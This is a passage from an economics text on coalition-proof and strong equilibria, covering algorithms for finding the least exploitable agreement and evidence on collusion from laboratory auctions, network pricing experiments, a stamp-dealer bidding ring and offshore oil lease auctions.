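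Liu and colleagues avoid writing all of these out by treating the problem as a game between a "correlator", who chooses the agreement, and a "deviator", who chooses a coalition and its joint move. The deviator receives the coalition's average gain, and the correlator loses the same amount. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the deviator proposes joint cooperation half the time, defection by player 1 alone a quarter of the time, and defection by player 2 alone a quarter of the time. The correlator then loses 0.2 if the agreement has both players defect or both cooperate, and 0.1 if it has exactly one defect. No agreement can therefore guarantee a loss below 0.1.

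The algorithm plays this game many times. In each round, both sides choose the fixed move that would have done best against the other's earlier moves, after adding a little random noise. The average of the correlator's choices approaches the best agreement. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The running time of each round depends on the network in which two participants are linked if some player's payoff depends on both of their actions. The network's treewidth measures how far it is from a tree. Treewidth is 1 for a tree and one less than the number of participants if everyone is linked to everyone else. The running time grows exponentially with the treewidth and, apart from the number of coalitions, only modestly with the number of participants.

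Suppose ten shops stand in a row, and each competes only with its immediate neighbours. The treewidth is 2, so the algorithm can work with three shops at a time, checking 125 combinations of prices at each step instead of 9,765,625 at once. Now add a wholesaler who supplies all ten shops and whose profit depends on all their prices. Every participant is then linked to every other, and the treewidth rises to 10. The same problem arises in an auction where any bid can change anyone's price. The method therefore seems better suited to local competition than to markets with a central seller or intermediary.

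Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on treewidth, assuming a standard conjecture about how hard logical formulas are to solve. They also prove that minimising the largest gain is NP-hard even if the only coalitions are single players. It is easy to find an agreement with a shared signal that no player gains by abandoning in advance. But the best agreement may make any player who deviates strictly worse off, and finding the largest such safety margin can be as hard as dividing goods by lottery so that the worst-off person gets as much as possible.

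A measure closer to Aumann's test would use the smallest gain in the coalition, since every member has to benefit. This version is NP-hard to approximate even in games small enough to write out in full. The average gain is easier to compute because it is linear. For any agreement, the coalition's best deviation is some fixed joint move, and a linear program can compare all such moves. The smallest gain is a weighted average with all the weight on whichever member gains least. The program then has to choose both the agreement and the weights, and their product makes the problem nonlinear.

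In the experiments, standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. In random games, coalitions could exploit the agreements these algorithms reached much more than the least exploitable agreement possible. But among the agreements that no single player gains by abandoning in advance, the least exploitable one came close to that minimum. So a designer may often be able to protect against groups without giving up much protection against individuals.

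### Stating a partial result

Few analysts can check every group and every strategy, so a result should state which groups, strategies and payments the analyst considered. Take honest bidding in the one-item second-price auction with values of 10, 8 and 3. If the bidders can pay each other, its coalition exploitability is 2.5 for groups of up to two, because bidders 1 and 2 can save 5 together. It rises to 2.67 when all three can collude, because they can save the whole price of 8. If they can't pay each other and nobody randomises, honest bidding is a strong Nash equilibrium.

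A more useful report on the market with ten participants might read: "If everyone else plays as before, no group of up to three participants can raise its members' average payoff by more than 0.05 by agreeing to switch to other fixed actions. We checked all 16,175 such moves but did not check larger groups or randomised plans." The reader can then judge whether a group of four is realistic and whether a gain of 0.05 exceeds the cost of organising a group.

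The tolerance needs a unit and a rule for combining the members' gains. Mona Rahn and Guido Schäfer limit both group size and gain, but they count a group only if it can raise every member's payoff by at least a given factor. With a factor of 2, the group must be able to at least double each member's payoff. Ruling out such groups is a much weaker guarantee than capping the average gain at 0.05, even if both results cover the same groups.

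A partial search can prove that a market fails, because one profitable deviation is enough. If it finds none, it shows only that the deviations it tried aren't profitable. The largest gain found is a lower bound on the true exploitability. Theorems can sometimes cover the deviations the search left out. Gafni's, for example, shows that some blockchain fee rules need no separate check for groups larger than the producer and two users.

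### Prices and resale

All these methods need a finite list of actions, but prices, upfront payments and fees can take any value. The usual remedy is to round them, which can change the answer. For example, the two rival firms that each sell a quantity equal to 1 minus their own price plus half their rival's price have only one Nash equilibrium, in which both charge 0.667. If they can charge only 0.5, 0.75 or 1, there are two equilibria, with both firms charging either 0.5 or 0.75. Both firms are better off at 0.75, so that equilibrium is the coalition-proof one.

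At 0.75, however, a firm that could choose any price would gain about 0.004 by charging 0.69. The firms' move from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore looks self-enforcing only because prices are rounded. A finer grid reduces this error but requires more checks.

Private information makes the list of actions much longer, because a strategy must then specify a bid for every value the bidder might have. With ten possible values and ten possible bids, each bidder has ten billion strategies, and a pair has 10²⁰ joint strategies.

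Resale adds stages, and a strategy must specify an action for every possible outcome of the earlier stages. In a prisoner's dilemma played twice, each player has 2 × 2⁴ = 32 strategies. If the ten participants with five actions each play twice, a strategy must specify a second action for each of the 9,765,625 possible outcomes of the first round. The payoffs also depend on what a reseller infers from bids he didn't expect, and a payoff table has to take those inferences as given.

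Garratt and colleagues relied on a proof about plans of one simple form, in which bidders below a threshold drop out. A computer could look for a better threshold, or for a price at which a designated bidder would gain by dropping out. It would have to search a far larger space to find a group that gains from another kind of plan, such as the coin toss that two losing bidders can use against a reseller.

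## Checking the prediction against laboratory and market data

The group tests predict which agreements people would break together, but only data can show whether people notice these opportunities and trust each other enough to take them. In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs, so they know every equilibrium in advance. In a market, they have to estimate what each bidder thought an item was worth, often from bids that a collusive ring may have distorted.

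### Three strangers and a chat window

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, had 69 groups play three-player matching pennies once for money. Each player chose a circle or a square. If all three choices matched, players 1 and 2 earned $7.50 each, and otherwise player 3 earned $15. Before choosing, the players could type messages for 15 minutes, either to the whole group or privately to one other player. They stayed anonymous, so nobody could credibly promise a payment or punish a broken promise.

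| | Players 1 and 2 match | Players 1 and 2 win |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria without randomising | 100% | 0% |
| Nash equilibrium in which everyone randomises alone | 50% | 25% |
| Coalition-proof correlated equilibrium | 100% | 50% |
| Observed in 69 groups | 86% | 45% |

Players 1 and 2 matched in 59 groups, compared with about 35 if they had chosen independently. To allow for mistakes, Moreno and Wooders assume that each player sometimes picks a shape at random. If the chance of this is 16 percent, the coalition-proof correlated equilibrium fits the data. No mixture of the three Nash equilibria fits the data at any error rate.

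The transcripts explain most of the ten failures. In four groups, one partner seems to have caused confusion by proposing a last-minute change, and in three, a player chose a different shape from the one agreed. Failures were rarer with practice. In further sessions, subjects played three times with new partners, and the pair failed to match in 2 of the 20 first plays but only 1 of the 40 later ones.

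The experiment is strong evidence that people who can talk will correlate their choices. It provides little evidence on whether the strong or the coalition-proof criterion is better, because players 1 and 2 always want the same thing, so neither is tempted to cheat the other. The predicted agreement survives every joint deviation, self-enforcing or not. The game also has no strong or coalition-proof equilibrium in ordinary strategies, so the data can't be used to test those predictions directly. The prediction that players choose each shape half the time is easy to satisfy, and Moreno and Wooders suggest games with uneven odds as a harder test.

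### Auctions in which bidders can talk and pay

Bidders in an auction have a reason to cheat each other. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, Agranov and Yariv (2017) ran one-item auctions with 388 subjects, who met a randomly chosen opponent in each round. Each subject's value for the item was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 points, with a point worth one cent. Some pairs could not communicate, some could chat after seeing their values, and some could also send each other money once they knew the result, though nothing bound them to pay.

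The table shows the results for rounds 6 to 10, when the subjects had some experience. Agranov and Yariv count any price of at most 2 points as minimal.

| | Average price, first-price | Average price, second-price | Minimal prices, first-price | Minimal prices, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 50.2 | 48.3 | under 2% | under 2% |
| Chat | 36.5 | 28.3 | under 14% | under 23% |
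| Chat and voluntary payments | 8.7 | 8.0 | 71% | 79% |

Subjects who couldn't talk overbid relative to the equilibrium without collusion, where the price averages 33.3 in both formats. When subjects could chat and pay each other, about 85 percent of pairs discussed the same plan, in which both reveal their values and the one with the higher value wins at a price near zero. About two thirds of pairs carried it out. After a low price, winners gave the loser 44 percent of their gain on average, and the most common share was half.

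The coalition-proof test predicts poorly here, with errors in both directions. With chat alone, it predicts more collusion in second-price auctions than Agranov and Yariv observed. When values are evenly spread, as they were here, tossing a coin to decide who wins is self-enforcing and gives almost every bidder more than honest bidding does. Yet fewer than a quarter of these auctions ended at a minimal price. Perhaps bidders who expect to win anyway find the coin toss unattractive because they gain little from it. A bidder with a value of 90 expects 45 from the coin toss and 40.5 from honest bidding.

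Coalition-proof equilibrium predicts too little collusion when bidders can pay each other. It implies that the option to pay should change nothing, because a winner who cares only about money would keep all of it. Strong Nash equilibrium counts the deal as a possible deviation whether or not the winner would pay, so it would have given the seller a better warning.

Adding a dislike of cheating to the payoffs can rescue the coalition-proof test by making the deal self-enforcing, but a seller can't observe how strong that dislike is. In the experiment, a winner could keep at most a dollar by cheating, and each subject had to trust only one other person. Promises might have been less reliable with larger sums or larger rings.

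The auction format did not significantly affect how often pairs colluded. This contradicts the theory that rings that can't control their members' bids should struggle in first-price auctions. Agranov and Yariv mention a different defence against collusion, the "Amsterdam" auction, which pays a premium to the strongest losing bidder. When Hu, Offerman and Onderstal tested it in 2011, their subjects formed fewer rings than in standard auctions.

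Repeated meetings, a common explanation for collusion, helped bidders less than payments did. In first-price auctions, bidders who met repeatedly and could chat paid significantly higher prices than strangers who could chat and pay each other. The repeat bidders also took turns winning, so the item often went to the bidder who valued it less. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, found that bidders in repeated ascending auctions for several items often reached low prices without talking, by signalling through their bids and dividing the items.

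### Speculators in the laboratory

When a buyer faces a speculator who can resell, value bidding and an equilibrium in which the buyer lets the speculator win are both coalition-proof, so coalition-proofness rules out neither. In *Auctions with Speculators* (Garratt and Georganas, 2021), 352 subjects played 40 rounds each of second-price auctions of this kind. The ordinary bidders' values were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and nobody could communicate. In the speculative equilibrium that Garratt and Georganas expected, an ordinary bidder always bids 0, the speculator bids at least 50, and the resale price is 50.

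When each speculator faced one ordinary bidder and opponents changed every round, 58 percent of speculators' bids were 50 or higher. Ordinary bidders were slower to lower their bids, and the share of their bids below 5 rose from 8 percent in the first ten rounds to 20 percent in the last ten. Both sides played the speculative equilibrium in only 8.2 percent of auctions, and value bidding in 6.4 percent. When the same two bidders stayed paired, they learned to coordinate, and their share of speculative outcomes rose from 9 to 22 percent over the session.

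With two ordinary bidders, all three subjects played the speculative equilibrium in 0.2 percent of auctions. The seller earned 44.8 on average and would have earned 32.7 under value bidding. This shouldn't reassure a seller much, because the extra revenue came from overbidding, and speculators who won lost 32 points on average. Professional speculators would stop or change their approach, and revenue was already falling, from 50.5 in the first ten rounds to 38.6 in the last ten. The speculators in the laboratory had nothing else to do, so boredom may also have encouraged them to bid.

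In auctions of several items, ordinary bidders were more willing to let others win. Pagnozzi and Saral (2017), in *Demand Reduction in Multi-Object Auctions with Resale*, found that bidders with high values bid for fewer items when they could buy the rest later, while those with low values speculated. Rules that made the resale market work better lowered the seller's revenue. In their 2019 paper, *Entry by Successful Speculators in Auctions with Resale*, one ordinary bidder faced one or two speculators in a two-item auction. The bidder let speculators win and bought from them afterwards, which encouraged more speculators to enter, and the speculators usually made a profit.

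These auctions do not test the scheme in which a public signal names a designated bidder, because no subject saw such a signal. They do suggest that bidders find a collusive resale equilibrium more easily when they are few, meet repeatedly, or have several items to divide.

### Intermediaries that set prices

*Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2014) studies goods that travel from a source to a destination through intermediaries, each of whom posts a price. The good takes the cheapest route if the total price is no more than the good's value. An intermediary is "critical" if every route passes through it, as Eurostar is for a train journey from London to Paris.

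This game has many Nash equilibria. Suppose the good is worth 1, there are two routes with two intermediaries each, and prices move in steps of 0.01. If the first pair charge 0.50 each and the second pair charge 1 each, nobody gains by deviating alone. A member of the second pair can't win the traffic, because the partner's price alone equals the good's full value.

The second pair can win the trade by jointly charging 0.49 and 0.50. Neither member then gains by changing price again, so the original equilibrium isn't coalition-proof. The same argument rules out every equilibrium with fixed prices more than a step or two above zero. The strong Nash test is too strict, because all four could agree to charge 0.50 and expect 0.25 each, so no outcome passes it.

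If both routes also need a fifth intermediary, then by the same reasoning it takes nearly all of the value and the other four get almost nothing.

Choi and colleagues observed this pattern in their experiments. Intermediaries took a large share of the surplus only when some of them were critical, and the critical ones set high prices and took most of it. Trade almost always happened. Choi and colleagues found that standard refinements of Nash equilibrium were either too strict to leave any equilibrium or too loose to choose one, so the coalition-proof test seems useful here. It still can't predict how two critical intermediaries will divide the surplus, because any split that adds up to 1 passes. Subjects usually split it equally.

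The experiments don't show that participants deviated as a group, since ordinary undercutting over many rounds could also bring prices down. Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv also found efficient trade in an earlier experiment, in networks where every intermediary had competitors.

When intermediaries don't know what the good is worth, the double markup returns. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, four intermediaries in a row charge 0.2 each and the good sells a fifth of the time, compared with half the time with one intermediary. In the experiments, prices and the efficiency of trade also depended on the length of the chain, and especially on the number of critical intermediaries.

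The pattern is less clear in large networks. *Trading in Complex Networks* reports that prices were higher and trade less efficient in "small-world" networks, where most links are local and a few are long, than in random ones. An intermediary's location had little effect on the price it set. Results from a network of five firms may therefore not hold in a network of fifty.

Search engines sell the space beside search results by auction, and many advertisers bid through an agency that also represents their rivals. Francesco Decarolis, Maris Goldmanis and Antonio Penta compared the auction format that Google used with the VCG auction, and concluded that the VCG auction raises more revenue and is more efficient when one agency coordinates its clients' bids.

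In 2021, Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti estimated the size of the effect from nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. Mergers between agencies were useful evidence because they put competing advertisers under the same bidder, which changed who could coordinate. The average rise in concentration from these mergers reduced Google's revenue by about 11 percent. But a larger agency also has more data and may bid better, so coordination may not account for the whole drop.

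### A ring with written records

John Asker's 2010 study shows how a bidding ring of eleven stamp dealers worked in the 1990s. The dealers held a private "knockout" auction before each public sale to decide which of them would get each lot. If the ring then won the lot, the dealer who got it paid the others according to their knockout bids.

This rule gave dealers a reason to bid more than a lot was worth to them in the knockout. In a simplified version, the winner pays a single partner half the difference between the partner's knockout bid and the public price. If the dealers value a lot at 10 and 8 and the public price is 3, the second dealer receives 2.5 by bidding 8 but 3 by bidding 9.

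But sometimes the exaggerated bid wins. If the first dealer values the lot at only 5, the second dealer's bid of 9 wins the knockout, and the ring bids up to 9 in the public sale. An outsider who values the lot at 8.50 loses it, and the ring pays 8.50 for something worth 8 to the second dealer. Asker estimated that the ring cost other bidders about as much as it cost the sellers.

Theory predicts that a ring with side payments can gain, and the dealers' ring did. The dealers used a crude rule for dividing the gains and accepted the waste from overbidding, which Graham and Marshall's ring center would have avoided by paying members fixed sums. A designer who assumes that every ring divides its gains perfectly will therefore misjudge who is harmed.

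Court cases also support the laboratory finding that voluntary payments work. Agranov and Yariv describe electrical contractors who discussed their bids for work at the Raleigh-Durham airport and chose one company to win. The winner paid the others only after receiving its own final payment.

### Oil companies that could collude but usually didn't

*Bidding rings and the winner's curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2008) examines the US government's auctions of oil and gas drilling leases off Louisiana and Texas between 1954 and 1970. Companies could legally bid jointly under enforceable contracts, share the costs and pool their seismic surveys. The data cover 1,260 tracts that received bids.

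The twelve most active companies nevertheless made most of their bids alone. Hendricks and colleagues counted how many of the twelve had shown an interest in the area around each tract. Only 3.4 percent of the twelve's bids were joint on tracts where two had shown an interest, compared with 24.1 percent where all twelve had. Joint bids were rarest on marginal tracts, although an agreement between two companies could have saved a lot of money there. The winning bid on those tracts averaged over 1 million dollars, and the minimum price was about 75,000.

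Their explanation is that a company with a promising survey may not want partners. Suppose a tract is worth 8 after costs if at least one of two companies has a good survey. A company with a good survey expects the other to have one too with probability $q$. By competing, it expects to gain $8(1-q)$, because it profits only when the other has a poor survey and stays out. If they bid jointly and share equally, it gets 4 for certain. It therefore prefers to compete whenever $q$ is below one half, as it probably is on a marginal tract.

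This explanation depends on what rivals learn when a company refuses to join a partnership. If they inferred that the tract was valuable, they would bid more, and refusing would be less profitable. Hendricks and colleagues show that in this case, when the tract is worth the same to every company, it is an equilibrium for all of them to join. They think this case doesn't apply here because companies negotiated over blocks of 25 to 50 tracts, so rivals could infer little about any particular tract from a refusal.

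Hendricks and colleagues also considered whether companies feared that the government would reject joint bids. Among the highest bids, it rejected 1.8 percent of joint bids and 7.9 percent of solo bids. Partners may also have used their talks to coordinate their solo bids elsewhere. Hendricks and colleagues found no sign of this outside the areas where partners bid together, but nobody can observe the surveys or the conversations.

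These auctions are consistent with the theory of collusion under private information, in which strong bidders may veto a group that would benefit its members on average. In the laboratory auctions, by contrast, most subjects shared their values truthfully once payments were possible. The oil companies had far more at stake than the laboratory subjects, and they guarded their methods of reading seismic data.

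### Groups that nobody detects

Enough data can reveal coordination within a group. In matching pennies, a single match could easily be chance, but 59 matches in 69 plays are very hard to explain that way. The records of a knockout auction are even stronger evidence, but investigators usually get them only after a ring has been caught.

Finding no ring in an auction is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a fifth of the auctions in some market have a ring, and investigators find 30 percent of the rings and never accuse an honest bidder. Out of 100 auctions, they find 6 rings and miss 14. About 15 percent of the other 94 auctions therefore still have a ring, compared with 20 percent of all auctions before the investigation.

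The rings that investigators find may also be unrepresentative. Agranov and Yariv count 438 bid-rigging cases among 1,423 US antitrust cases, and 148 of the 438 explicitly mention payments between bidders. Payments leave evidence, so rings that take turns or toss coins instead of paying each other may be more common than these figures suggest.

An auction's mechanism may be vulnerable to collusion even if the auction has no ring. The bidders may not know each other, may fear prosecution, or may not have thought of colluding. Agranov and Yariv's second-price auction had the same rules in all three treatments. A seller who had seen only the pairs that couldn't communicate would have found almost no minimal prices and might have judged the auction safe. Allowing chat and voluntary payments raised the share of minimal prices to 79 percent.

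Better evidence comes from changes in what groups can do that don't affect the rest of the market. Agranov and Yariv could switch the chat window on and off, and agency mergers changed which search advertisers could coordinate. In 1975, Congress barred the eight largest oil companies from bidding jointly with each other on offshore leases. A researcher could compare bids before and after such a ban, but would have to separate its effect from that of other changes, such as movements in the oil price.
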